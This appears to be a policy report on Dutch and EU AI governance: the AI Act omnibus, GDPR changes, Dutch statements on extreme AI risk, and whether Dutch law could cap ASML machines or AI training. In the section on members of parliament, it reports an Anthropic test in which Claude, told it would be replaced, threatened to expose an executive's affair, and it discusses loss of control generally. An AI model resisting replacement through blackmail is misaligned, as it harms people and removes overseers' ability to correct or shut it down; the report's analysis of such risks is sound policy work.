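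### Enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI

The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models. The Commission proposed also giving it exclusive power over AI systems built on such a model when the same company provides both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Otherwise, national authorities would supervise ChatGPT while the AI Office supervised the model inside it.

In March, Aerdts wrote that more organisations, perhaps including public bodies, may develop their own general-purpose models. If a police force built both a model and a system for analysing evidence, an EU office would have exclusive power to supervise how the police used the system. She wrote that this could be a problem because supervising courts and law enforcement is not an exclusive power of the Union. An exception won enough support in the Council, and Aerdts later named the result as one of four Dutch successes. Under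 this arrangement, the AI Office would supervise general-purpose AI centrally, while national authorities would keep their role in specific national matters.

This fits the Dutch wish in 2023 for European supervision of the largest models. In its public statements in 2026, the cabinet discussed who should enforce the rules but said little about the code of practice. The best guide to its view of the code is therefore still its December 2023 position that codes can fill in the details of legal duties if backed by strong enforcement.

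According to Van Weel, the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff, 38 of them additional, for its new tasks under the Commission's proposal. The cabinet wanted the existing EU budget to cover the cost. It takes the same position on other EU proposals, so this was probably not a judgement on the AI Office, but it could make the supervision the Netherlands asked for harder to deliver.

### The Digital Omnibus

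The Digital Omnibus could matter more to companies that train general-purpose models, because it would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Companies may already use personal data without consent if their "legitimate interest" outweighs the interests of the people concerned, which they must assess case by case. As the cabinet read the proposal, AI developers could assume that training a model always passes this test. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and to let developers keep sensitive data in their training sets when removing it would be too difficult.

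The cabinet had serious concerns about these changes. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary responsible for privacy law, told the Senate in March that the Netherlands had asked the Council to delete the new definition and also wanted to delete the exception for sensitive training data. In her view, the definition would lower protection without simplifying anything. The cabinet did accept some changes to the GDPR, including the use of biometric data to verify people's identity, for instance when they unlock a phone.

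The Netherlands looked for allies on other parts of the law. It joined France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden in writing a non-paper against a single European reporting point for cyber incidents. The six governments warned that collecting sensitive reports from 27 countries in one place would create a security risk, and proposed a website that would direct companies to the right national authority. The six countries have over 60% of the EU's population, far more than they need to block a law. A second non-paper, written with Austria, Belgium and Italy, defended rules that protect small businesses selling through online platforms.

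On privacy, however, Dutch ministers told the Senate in a letter of 6 July that they were no longer sure of enough support to bring the GDPR changes into line with Dutch aims (Rijksoverheid, 2026). More governments had come to favour deeper changes to the GDPR in the preceding weeks. Cyprus had hoped to get a Council mandate on 26 June but did not succeed, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Voortgang onderhandelingen Omnibus Digitaal* (2026).

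Ireland then took over the Council presidency, and the ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October. On 2 November the cabinet sent the Tweede Kamer *Raadscompromis Omnibus Digitaal oktober 2026* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), which assesses the mandate against the original Dutch aims. The mandate allows trilogues with the European Parliament to begin, so the text can still change.

### The Apply AI strategy

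The cabinet also had to respond to the Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025, which makes about €1 billion available up to 2027 to spread the use of AI in 11 sectors, from health care to defence. The strategy includes a "Frontier AI" initiative to bring leading European organisations together to develop advanced AI.

The Dutch government supported most of the EU's Apply AI strategy but doubted that its funding would be enough. Van Weel (2025), in *Mededeling Apply AI-strategie*, wrote that Europe could not lead in every kind of advanced AI and should choose areas where it was already strong or that were essential to its independence. He did not object to Europe building more powerful AI, but he questioned whether the Frontier AI initiative could achieve its goals, given its broad scope and the high cost of developing such systems.

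The Dutch government has little direct say over the money. Economics minister Karremans (2026) told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen over 'Fiche* that member states had no mechanism for deciding how to divide it among the initiatives. They can influence spending by choosing which projects to co-finance. The Netherlands is investing €131 million in an "AI factory" in Groningen, part of a European network that gives organisations access to computing power. When Karremans answered in February, the cabinet had not reserved money for a much larger "gigafactory", although Dutch companies were interested in building one.

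### Simplification or retreat

The cabinet said the AI omnibus simplified the AI Act without changing its aims. Aerdts argued that large technology companies can cope with complex laws, but small companies and local governments often have few or no lawyers. Without the omnibus, they would also have had to meet the high-risk requirements before the necessary standards and guidance were ready. The Commission expected the omnibus to save businesses €297 million to €433 million.

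Critics thought the changes weakened protection. At the March hearing, Van de Sanden and Fiers feared that the delay would mainly benefit the large American companies. They asked why the EU was changing untested rules instead of issuing guidance first. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights called the Digital Omnibus worrying for fundamental rights, according to Rijksoverheid. The cabinet shared some of this criticism. It had wanted a proper impact assessment of the more far-reaching proposals, but Aerdts told the senators that it had failed to get one.

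The cabinet is mostly right that the content of the rules for high-risk systems survives, but critics are right that the delay weakens protection. A company that ranks job applicants with AI will eventually have to meet largely the same requirements, but an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection that was due to start in August 2026 under the original Act. The machinery compromise is a clearer loss, because the requirements now depend on another change in the law. In both cases the Netherlands had asked for more protection than it got.

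Raposo makes the opposite criticism, that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and finds the Omnibus AI's changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right that the EU has mainly gained time, the Act keeps both its aims and the burdens that the Omnibus AI was supposed to reduce.

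## What Dutch governments say about extreme AI risk and halting development

While the EU was completing the Omnibus AI, the Tweede Kamer's committee on government spending asked the cabinet what it would do if AI became smarter than people, and where the line lay at which "we" would stop its development or regulate it further. On 16 June 2026, Aerdts (2026) replied that no such line exists and that the law does not forbid AI development at any point.

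### A policy without a stopping point

Aerdts expects AI to improve step by step and outperform many people at more and more tasks, so that its effect on the economy, work and education grows gradually but steadily. Since nobody can foresee exactly how, the cabinet does not plan for one specific scenario. It wants to follow developments closely and decide how to respond once it sees their effects.

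This approach is reasonable for slow changes. If AI starts to replace translators, a government can watch employment figures and pay for retraining. But waiting for visible effects might leave it too late to respond to loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. A government that took this possibility seriously, without assuming it will happen, would decide in advance which test results or incidents should trigger action, but the June answers contain no such plan.

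The cabinet also relies more than it admits on a scenario in which AI resembles earlier technologies. In the same answers, it expects no lasting rise in unemployment, because earlier automation did not reduce total employment, though it adds that much is uncertain and that it will monitor the labour market.

Aerdts called the AI Act the main framework for regulation. The Act bans AI systems for certain uses because they pose an "unacceptable risk". She also pointed to its duties to evaluate and reduce systemic risks from general-purpose models, which depend partly on the computing power used in training. She noted that the EU can adjust the risk categories as AI changes.

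These duties do not limit how far a model may exceed the threshold. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, which is the closest the Act comes to halting development, but the company could go on training the model's successor in California. The Act's code of practice requires signatories to examine the risk of losing human control, so the framework the cabinet chose covers a risk that the cabinet did not mention, even when a committee asked about AI smarter than people.

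An earlier prime minister, Mark Rutte, went further than Aerdts and argued against a halt. In June 2023, a few months after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, he rejected a "pause button" that would give governments time to think. He said that progress cannot be stopped and that people should not want to stop it, but that they should steer it well. Hart van Nederland's *Rutte ziet niks in pauzeren ontwikkeling AI* (2023) also reports his view that any new rules should be made together with industry. Aerdts described the current law and did not repeat Rutte's argument, so a Dutch government is freer to support a limit later than if she had rejected one outright.

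### Dependence on American companies

The committee also asked whether dependence on the United States, and on American AI companies in particular, affects the government's willingness or ability to regulate AI. Aerdts said it does not, citing the AI Act, which covers every AI system sold in the EU, wherever it was developed. But she called reducing this dependence essential, so that nobody can use access to AI to put pressure on the Netherlands or the EU.

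Four days earlier, Anthropic had switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an American export control decision. In answers to parliament on 31 August, Aerdts (2026) confirmed that Dutch users had lost access and that nobody had warned the cabinet. By then the United States had ended the restrictions. She considered the direct economic damage small because companies could switch to other good models. But she acknowledged that Europe had no comparable model and that a similar decision might do more harm in future.

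The AI Act shows that Europe can pass rules while depending on American AI, but enforcing them would be harder. If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of a model that Dutch hospitals and companies used every day, the order would harm them too, and Washington might respond by restricting access to other models. The cabinet evidently thinks such pressure is possible, because it is trying to prevent it.

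The cabinet treated the June episode mainly as a problem of access. According to a decision note by the Ministerie van EZK (2026), the economics ministry, the cabinet's answers to parliament on 30 June stressed the need for stronger Dutch and European AI. The episode also showed that a government can quickly stop the use of an advanced model when the developer is under its jurisdiction, but the Netherlands has no such developer.

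### Which risks the cabinets have named

In January 2024 the Dutch cabinet published *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI*, its vision on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. In the accompanying letter, it named disinformation, discrimination, inequality and the disruption of vital processes as risks. The vision's actions fall under six headings: cooperation, close monitoring of developments, legislation, knowledge and skills, innovation, and supervision.

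The vision also touched on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In written questions, members of one party in the Tweede Kamer said this part was not very concrete, and asked what the Netherlands was doing about AGI and whether the government would develop a strategy for it.

On 14 May 2024, Jesse Six Dijkstra and other members proposed a motion that led to two of the main Dutch documents on AI and security. Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) told parliament that a threat analysis of 9 December 2024 had met the motion's first request and an international AI strategy carried out the rest. The civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) wrote the analysis with the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV).

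The three organisations concluded that AI will probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. For example, it could help a hostile state find weaknesses in Dutch networks faster. This conclusion is about people who use AI to do harm, whereas loss of control over AI would be a new threat. When the cabinet cited the conclusion a year later, it did not attribute any warning about loss of control to the services.

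It did so in its reply to the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which advises the government on foreign policy. In June 2025 the AIV had warned of a growing danger to the democratic rule of law and wanted the government to pay more attention to it in foreign policy. Its recommendations included keeping the existing EU rules and working internationally to eliminate the most harmful forms of AI.

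The Dutch cabinet (2025) fully endorsed the council's analysis in its reply of 12 December 2025. It named the services' finding, the concentration of power in a few technology companies, and the effects of AI on human rights and democracy. It mentioned AGI only as a breakthrough that the United States and China are racing to reach first, and did not mention losing control of it.

The reply lists many international activities, including support for the Council of Europe's convention on AI and Dutch work on norms for military AI, but no plan to eliminate particular forms of AI. The cabinet instead supported efforts to present Europe abroad as a place that invests in trustworthy AI rather than one that restricts it. It also admitted that international norms on military AI had limited prospects because the major powers' interests diverge.

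The Netherlands has acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI at least once. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it joined the other participating countries in agreeing a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm and of unintended problems in controlling advanced AI. A foreign negotiator could cite the declaration to the Dutch government, but it contains no binding limits, and the cabinet's later policy letters make little use of its warning.

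The most recent general statement is the Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Aerdts sent to parliament on 6 November 2026. It begins by saying that AI could profoundly change society, the economy, government and national security, and that this change is already well under way. According to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), the cabinet warns of hackers and disinformation and wants to avoid relying on a handful of foreign companies. Neither that article nor Gore-Langton's *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (2026) reports anything in the vision about loss of control.

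When Aerdts presented the vision, she asked where the Netherlands wants to lead and where it should "draw the line", a question close to the committee's. She seems to have meant limits on the uses of AI rather than on its development. IO+ reports that the cabinet considers some technically feasible uses undesirable for society, and that the public will be able to discuss online the opportunities and limits of AI in 2027 and 2028. The cabinet also plans a programme to strengthen digital resilience and has set aside €120 million for a European AI project.

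### The international AI strategy

On 3 July 2026, the cabinet published the international AI strategy it had promised in response to the Six Dijkstra motion. The strategy's three goals are a more competitive Dutch and European AI sector, less dependence on others, and the responsible and safe use of AI.

*De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* describes the risks of AI more fully than the earlier letters did. The risks it describes include cyberattacks and disinformation, systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, changes in warfare, the energy use of data centres and the erosion of human autonomy. Unpredictable behaviour comes closest to loss of control, but the cabinet does not discuss a system that people can no longer stop. A footnote cites the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment of AI risks.

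The strategy proposes no binding limit on AI development, chips or chipmaking machines. Its most relevant sentence says the Netherlands will explore "compute governance" with like-minded countries to limit the risks of misuse and escalation. Compute governance refers to policies that use chips and data centres to monitor or control what AI developers do.

Compute governance could mean that data centres must tell the government about very large customers, or that governments agree to ban training models above a certain size. The cabinet doesn't say which forms it has in mind, but its references to "responsible use" and oversight of powerful AI infrastructure suggest reporting and monitoring more than a cap. Still, a country that wanted Dutch support for a limit on AI training could start from this sentence, since the cabinet has already agreed to explore compute governance.

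Elsewhere in the strategy, the cabinet seeks international agreements on the safe development of AI, on access to it and its use, and on responding to crises. It also wants to join an international network that works on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. These plans would help governments notice a dangerous model, but they include no decision about what to do once one is found.

The cabinet is open to binding international rules. It is trying to persuade more countries to join the legally binding Council of Europe convention, and the Netherlands chairs the United Nations group that studies whether autonomous weapons need new agreements. But the cabinet considers existing international efforts on AI fragmented and often ineffective, and wants to concentrate on a few coalitions with a good chance of success. A worldwide halt would not be an obvious choice under this approach, because the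 United States and China would both have to accept it.

Some of the strategy would also conflict with a limit on chips, because the cabinet wants Europe to have more AI infrastructure and produce more semiconductors. A worldwide cap on new chips would make it harder for Europe to catch up, unless the agreement reserved a share for countries that now have little computing power. A Dutch government could reasonably ask for such a share in return for its consent.

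The cabinet will report to parliament in writing on the strategy every two years and promises to reconsider its goals then, but the strategy could become outdated well before that. Dutch users could not access Anthropic's most advanced models for part of the summer in which the cabinet published the strategy.

### Members of parliament who want limits

The most far-reaching Dutch proposal comes from Laurens Dassen, the leader of Volt, a party with few seats. In his June 2026 paper *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, he called on the cabinet to seek a worldwide coalition that would ban AI posing too great a risk to human dignity and agree a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. He also wanted European leaders to hold an AI summit that summer.

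Dassen begins his argument with loss of control. He describes a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to an executive's e-mail. Claude found out that the executive was having an affair and planned to replace it, and it threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead. Dassen asks what would happen if people tried to switch off an AI that managed the power grid. Anthropic's test used a fictional scenario and cannot show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. But it shows that a model can act against the people who are supposed to control it, which is a better reason to plan ahead than the general uncertainty the cabinet cites.

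The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, because inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but a company can copy a trained model in hours. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because developers need very large numbers of them and few factories can make them. Dassen therefore also proposes a verification mechanism in AI chips and their supply chain, which would let inspectors check where and how the chips are used. He wants the cabinet to encourage investors to discuss this with scientists and companies such as ASML.

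In *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), sent to parliament on 25 September, the cabinet agreed that AI's effects would keep growing in the coming years. It wanted to use the opportunities while keeping control over those effects, much the same position it had taken in June.

Dassen blames parliament as well as the cabinet. He counted three motions on AI in 2022, out of 5,010 on all subjects, and about 25 a year since then. Of the 69 he classified, 40 were mostly about the opportunities of AI and 29 expressed concern. Only eight called for regulation, and seven called for less of it. The count does not measure the quality of the motions, and it leaves out committee debates, where much of the Dutch discussion of AI rules took place. Still, it suggests that a cabinet that did nothing about extreme risk would face little pressure from the Tweede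 Kamer.

In an earlier motion, from 2023, Volt asked every ministry to analyse the possible effects of AI. Rutte called the idea too bureaucratic, but the Tweede Kamer adopted the motion. According to Dassen, Van Huffelen then answered with a single general letter instead of the separate analyses members had requested.

### Those who fear falling behind

Others in the Netherlands see too little AI as the larger danger. In November 2025 more than 50 entrepreneurs, researchers and other specialists presented the AI Deltaplan. They wrote that the country faced a "historic choice" and would become dependent on foreign technology if it did not act decisively. They asked for billions of euros in annual investment, new laws and new research institutes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive* (2025).

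The scenario report *Europe2031* describes how Europe slides into irrelevance if it continues its current AI policy. Members of parliament used it to ask the cabinet whether the summer of 2026 was the last realistic moment to change course. Aerdts replied on 31 August that precise predictions are inherently uncertain in such a fast-moving field, but that she shared the sense of urgency. She also acknowledged that Europe is behind the United States in computing power. The members had put Europe's share of the world total at about 5% and America's at about 80%. Aerdts traced these figures to research that Epoch AI published in June 2025.

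In *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), published on the same day as the November vision, the cabinet described the shared message of the AI Deltaplan and Europe2031 as a call to act now so that the Netherlands and Europe stay in charge of their own future. But it has not offered as much money as the experts demanded. According to Gore-Langton, the €120 million is the only amount in the November vision. Gore-Langton also quotes Dassen calling the vision "a toothless tiger". People who want strict limits and people who want faster development both complain about the limited funding.

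In its AI vision, the Christian Democratic CDA (2024) noted American calls for a pause but said that Europe had to catch up. In 2023 Prince Constantijn, the government's envoy for technology start-ups, criticised the cabinet for being too negative about AI.

Their best argument is that a country without advanced AI companies has little influence over how those companies behave and, as the June episode showed, can lose access to their products overnight. The cabinet accepts part of this in its international strategy, where it writes that Europe's own technology gives European rules more weight abroad. A pause in Europe alone would reduce Europe's influence and would hardly slow the leading developers, almost all of whom work in the United States and China.

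This is a strong objection to the Netherlands or Europe halting alone, but a much weaker one to a limit that applied to everyone, because Europe would not fall further behind if the leading American and Chinese developers also had to stop. The remaining question would be whether the others would keep their word, which is a matter of verification rather than Dutch competitiveness.

### Plans for a safety institute

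Both groups could support a Dutch safety institute. The organisation carrying out the AI Deltaplan is working on an "AI Impact and Safety Institute" to inform politicians about AI's effects on society. As of June, the government had not reserved any money to carry out the plan.

The cabinet has been studying whether to set up an independent institute modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models under agreements with their developers. In August, Aerdts expected advice on this in September. By November, the expected date had moved to December, according to Gore-Langton. Once it has the advice, the cabinet will decide whether to go ahead and what powers to give the institute.

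On extreme risks, an institute with the power to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would give the Dutch government its own evidence when it argued for a limit in Brussels or elsewhere. If the institute only studied disinformation or the labour market, it would add little to what universities and advisory councils already do. Even with testing powers, it could not take a model off the market, because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

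### ASML's machines and the risks of advanced AI

No Dutch cabinet appears to have publicly proposed limiting ASML's machines because of the risks of advanced AI. The explanatory notes to the export controls link the machines to military uses of chips and to weapons of mass destruction. The cabinet's AI documents describe ASML as an economic and strategic asset. The international strategy lists the company among Europe's strengths and says the semiconductor industry gives the Netherlands economic and diplomatic advantages. IO+ quotes the November vision as calling ASML a "unique asset in the global AI stack".

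In questions that Aerdts answered on 31 August, members of parliament asked what the cabinet was doing to develop more technologies on which other countries depend, "following the example of ASML", so that others would be less likely to cut the Netherlands off from AI. Aerdts briefly mentioned policies to make the country more competitive. She did not say whether the government would use ASML's position in negotiations to secure access to AI or to make AI safer.

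Dassen's verification proposal is the closest link between ASML and AI risk in these debates, but it applies to chips rather than ASML's machines. Nvidia and other chip designers would have to build the mechanism into their chips, and ASML could mainly contribute expertise and its knowledge of the supply chain. His summary of his proposals includes no limit on how many machines ASML may sell.

The cabinet could link its export controls on chipmaking machines to compute governance, which its strategy already supports exploring. The chips that such a policy would govern depend on machines from ASML in Veldhoven. To extend the controls to more machines for this purpose, the cabinet would have to go beyond the military reasons it has published so far.

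## Whether Dutch law alone could cap machines, output or AI training

No Dutch cabinet has proposed a numerical limit on chipmaking machines or a ban on training AI models, and Aerdts told parliament in June 2026 that there is no line at which AI development must stop. This section uses three hypothetical measures to examine how far a later cabinet could go without the rest of the EU: an export quota of 40 EUV machines a year, a cap on production at ASML's factory, and a ban on training AI models above a set amount of computation. No court has ruled on closely similar measures, so the analysis relies on the text of the treaties and on judgments about other goods, such as sausages and petrol.

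### A quota of 40 EUV machines

Suppose the trade minister ordered that no more than 40 EUV machines a year be exported from the Netherlands to countries outside the EU. That quota would block roughly half of the 85 or so standard machines ASML should be able to make in 2027.

The EU's general law on exports is Regulation 2015/479, the European Parliament and Council's *Common rules for exports* (2015). Under Article 1, exports to countries outside the Union "shall not be subject to any quantitative restriction" unless the regulation allows it. A quota is the plainest example of such a restriction. The regulation succeeds the 1969 regulation that the Court of Justice applied to Werner's furnace.

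The minister would rely on Article 10, which lets a member state restrict the quantity of exports on grounds that include not only public security, as in Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation, but also the protection of human life and health. A cabinet that feared a catastrophe could therefore cite human life without pointing to a military use. Article 10 also appears to be the kind of specific permission the Court required in Werner, and the government could use it without asking the Commission first.

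There is a good argument for setting a numerical cap instead of judging each sale. If the danger depends on the world's total computing power, as global warming depends on total emissions, then no single machine is dangerous and only a cap on the total would address the danger.

But Article 10 applies "without prejudice to other Union provisions", and such provisions exist for EUV machines. These machines are listed in Annex I, so a member state cannot ban their export under Article 9. The general licence EU001 probably already lets ASML export them to buyers in the United States and Japan, and a Dutch quota would take that permission away. A court would probably conclude that the Union's system does not allow a member state to add its own ceiling.

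Even if Article 10 did apply, the quota would have to be proportionate, which means serving its aim consistently and restricting trade no more than necessary. The cabinet would need to explain why it allowed a fortieth machine but not a forty-first, and why a factory in Ireland could buy any number of machines even though its chips would train the same models.

A quota on the less precise immersion DUV machines would have a better chance. They are on the Dutch list, so Article 9 allows the minister to ban their export altogether. It is reasonable to argue that this power includes setting a quota, which restricts trade less than a ban. However, these machines matter less for advanced AI chips.

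The Commission has a clearer power to set export quotas than any member state. Under Article 6 of the export regulation, it may limit exports so that "the Union or all the Member States" can fulfil international undertakings. An undertaking by the Netherlands alone would not be enough, which makes it harder to argue that the Netherlands may set a similar quota by itself. When the Commission sets a quota, it must take existing contracts into account. It can also require authorisation for exports when essential products are scarce, as EU Monitor's *Regulation 2015/479* explains, and it did so for protective medical equipment in March 2020.

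### World trade rules

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, also prohibits export restrictions "made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". A licence that officials are free to refuse therefore counts as a restriction, and both a quota and a refusal are lawful only if an exception applies.

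In 2012 the EU joined the United States and Japan in using this rule to challenge China's export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China defended the quotas as conservation but lost in 2014, partly because it had not put comparable limits on its own industry. A Dutch quota that left factories in the EU free to buy would have much the same weakness.

The usual defence for export controls is Article XXI, under which a government may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must fall within one of a few categories. The two that could matter here cover trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and action taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels can review a government's claim that these circumstances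 exist, and that the link between the measure and the security interest must be at least plausible.

Refusing a machine to a factory that makes chips for the Chinese armed forces fits the military category well, but refusing one to a Taiwanese factory because 40 others have already left the Netherlands does not. The cabinet might call the race to build advanced AI an emergency in international relations. The 2019 panel described such an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Relations between the United States and China might qualify, but it would be a very strained reading to include a danger from the technology itself, with no hostile state behind it.

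Only governments can complain to the WTO. Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States could all do so, since their chipmakers would lose machines. ASML would struggle to use the GATT in a Dutch court, because the Court of Justice generally does not let companies rely on WTO rules. But the Commission can rely on them against a member state. In 2020 it persuaded the Court that a Hungarian law that drove a foreign-accredited university out of Budapest broke WTO rules on services. The Commission could bring a similar case against the Netherlands over a quota that the Commission would otherwise have to defend at the WTO.

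### Refusing licences without announcing a number

The minister might try to reach the same result by refusing licences. Each refusal would concern a particular buyer and use, and judges are usually reluctant to replace a government's assessment of a foreign threat with their own. The military category of the GATT exception was written for such decisions.

Export licensing can block all sales to one country, but it can hardly hold worldwide exports at 40 machines, because the reason for refusing a licence must have something to do with the buyer. Dutch administrative law requires the government to give reasons for its decisions and forbids it to use a power for any purpose other than the one parliament gave it for. If officials approved several machines for a Taiwanese factory in the spring and refused it an identical one in the autumn, they would need to explain what had changed. If the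 file showed that they had refused only because they had already approved 40 machines, ASML would have a good case against the refusal.

A Dutch quota on EUV machines is therefore probably unlawful. This conclusion is fairly firm because the quota would have to comply with the export regulation, the Dual-Use Regulation and the GATT, and it is open to challenge under each. ASML or a customer denied a machine could challenge the quota before a Dutch court, which must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law. The Commission or another member state could bring a case before the Court of Justice.

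### A ceiling on ASML's factory

If the Dutch parliament passed an act limiting ASML to 65 standard EUV machines a year, whoever buys them, the cap would treat Irish and Taiwanese customers alike, which removes one of the quota's main defects. It would also look less like trade policy. Under Article 6 TFEU, the EU may support and coordinate industrial policy, but it may not use that power to harmonise national laws. It shares power over the internal market with the member states, and no EU law sets how many lithography machines a factory may build. As a starting point, then, the Netherlands may set its own limit.

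The Netherlands has capped production before. For years, the economics minister capped gas extraction from the Groningen field because it caused earthquakes, and lowered the cap until regular production stopped in October 2023. Germany, Belgium and France had been buying this gas. In 2022, a Dutch law briefly limited coal-fired power stations to about a third of their full-capacity emissions, until the government dropped the limit because Russian gas was running short.

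Those caps dealt with harm from production itself. Gas extraction damaged houses, and coal plants emit carbon dioxide. Building a lithography machine in Veldhoven does no comparable damage. The danger the cabinet would be concerned about arises later, after one company has used the machine to make chips and another has used the chips to train a model, usually outside Europe.

No chip factory in the Netherlands uses EUV machines, so nearly every machine the cap prevented would have been exported. This makes the cap's purpose look more like foreign trade than industrial safety. The Court considered a measure's effect on exports in Werner, and the Commission could argue that the cap was in effect an export restriction, for which the Netherlands needed the Union's permission. The government could reply that the Court has also held that a measure is not trade policy merely because it affects trade.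 The cap is safer than the quota under the GATT, since Article XI is mainly about exports and a general production limit does not single them out.

### Deliveries to Ireland and Germany

Article 35 TFEU prohibits quantitative restrictions on exports between member states and measures with an equivalent effect. The cap would not mention exports, but it could make a chip factory in Ireland or Germany wait an extra year for a machine.

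The classic judgment on this article concerns a Dutch limit on production. The company Groenveld wanted to make horsemeat sausages, but a Dutch rule forbade sausage makers to do so. In 1979 the Court held that the treaty prohibits only measures that specifically restrict exports and treat them differently from domestic trade, to the advantage of the home market or home producers. The Dutch rule applied to sausages whether or not they were exported, so it was lawful. A cap on machines could be lawful for the same reason if it applied regardless of their destination, and this is the government's best argument.

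Other judgments make a Dutch cap look less safe. In Gysbrechts (2008), the Court applied the article to a Belgian consumer rule that covered all distance sales, because in practice it affected sales to other countries more. ASML sells almost nothing at home, so a similar argument against a cap on its machines would be easy to make. In 1974 the Court also ruled against a Dutch licensing system that limited the growing of hyacinth bulbs. It relied on the common market rules for plants and bulbs, which have no equivalent for chipmaking machines, but it accepted that a limit on growing bulbs can obstruct trade in them.

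If Article 35 applied, the government would need the exception in Article 36, which allows restrictions on grounds such as public security and the protection of human life, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The government must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Purely economic aims do not qualify, and the measure must be proportionate.

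Two cases show what such evidence might look like. Richardt (1991) concerned a machine for making memory chips, which Luxembourg had stopped on its way to the Soviet Union. The Court accepted that trade in strategic goods can affect public security, including a state's external security. In Campus Oil (1984), it allowed Ireland to make petrol importers buy part of their supply from a state refinery, because a modern country cannot function without fuel. But Ireland could do this only as far as needed to secure a minimum supply.

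The Dutch cabinet could not point to a hostile buyer, as Luxembourg could, or to an obvious minimum, as Ireland could. It would have to explain why 65 new machines a year are safe and 85 are not, and why stricter rules for AI developers would not work instead. Such rules would interfere much less with trade in the machines, which also make chips for phones and cars. A scientific consensus on a safe rate of growth in computing power would help a great deal, but none exists.

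### Production under the EU Chips Act

EU chip policy aims to increase production. The Chips Act of 2023 aimed to double Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030, mainly through subsidies. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed to replace it with a law described in the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) as a framework for strengthening the Union's semiconductor ecosystem. Its aims include support for advanced chip production in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026). More kinds of project would qualify for state support, including manufacturing equipment, according to Bits&Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (2026). The EU institutions hope to adopt the new law in the second quarter of 2027.

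Under the draft that Euronews (2026) described shortly before publication, the Commission could also organise joint purchasing in a crisis and ask subsidised chip plants to prioritise certain orders. Prioritising orders would change who gets scarce chips first without reducing how many a factory makes.

None of these aims amounts to a ban on national production caps. But the duty of sincere cooperation forbids member states to undermine the Union's objectives, and a Dutch cap would slow the supply of machines to the factories the Union is paying to attract. The European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* also lists fragmentation across member states among the problems the proposal should solve. The Commission would have a stronger case if the final law contained specific rules on equipment makers, because the Court rarely needs a general duty like sincere cooperation when a precise rule is available.

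### The order against Nexperia

Parliament would need time to pass a cap, so a minister who wanted to act quickly might look for an existing law instead. The most powerful candidate is the Goods Availability Act of 1952. Vincent Karremans, then economics minister, used it against the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, its first use since coming into force.

The act's original text in the Staatsblad (1952) defines goods as all things, movable or immovable, tangible or intangible, which includes factories and patents. But a minister may give an order only if it is necessary to keep goods available in preparation for an emergency. According to the government's explanatory memorandum to the bill, such an order may serve to prevent changes to the goods.

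Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Karremans, the minister of economic affairs, had received signals that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own. On 30 September 2025 he ordered Nexperia not to change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for up to a year, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). He could also block decisions that might harm the company's production, knowledge or continuity. In a letter to parliament on 14 October, he explained that Zhang's alleged actions threatened the supply of chips to European industry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

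Members of parliament asked Karremans which emergency he was preparing for. He answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* (2025) that a serious threat to Dutch economic security can count as one, and that the emergency only has to be conceivable, not in sight. He also said that the ministry had examined several measures and found no other that was both suitable and proportionate.

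On that reading, a disaster caused by advanced AI would surely be a conceivable emergency too. But a production cap would fit poorly with the act's purpose. Karremans wanted to keep chips and the means of making them available to Europe, and a cap would make machines scarcer. In a second letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), dated 19 November, he stressed that Nexperia's normal production and exports could, and even had to, continue. The act would be more useful for stopping ASML from moving its production abroad to escape a cap, which is close to how Karremans used it at Nexperia. The cap itself would need a new act of parliament.

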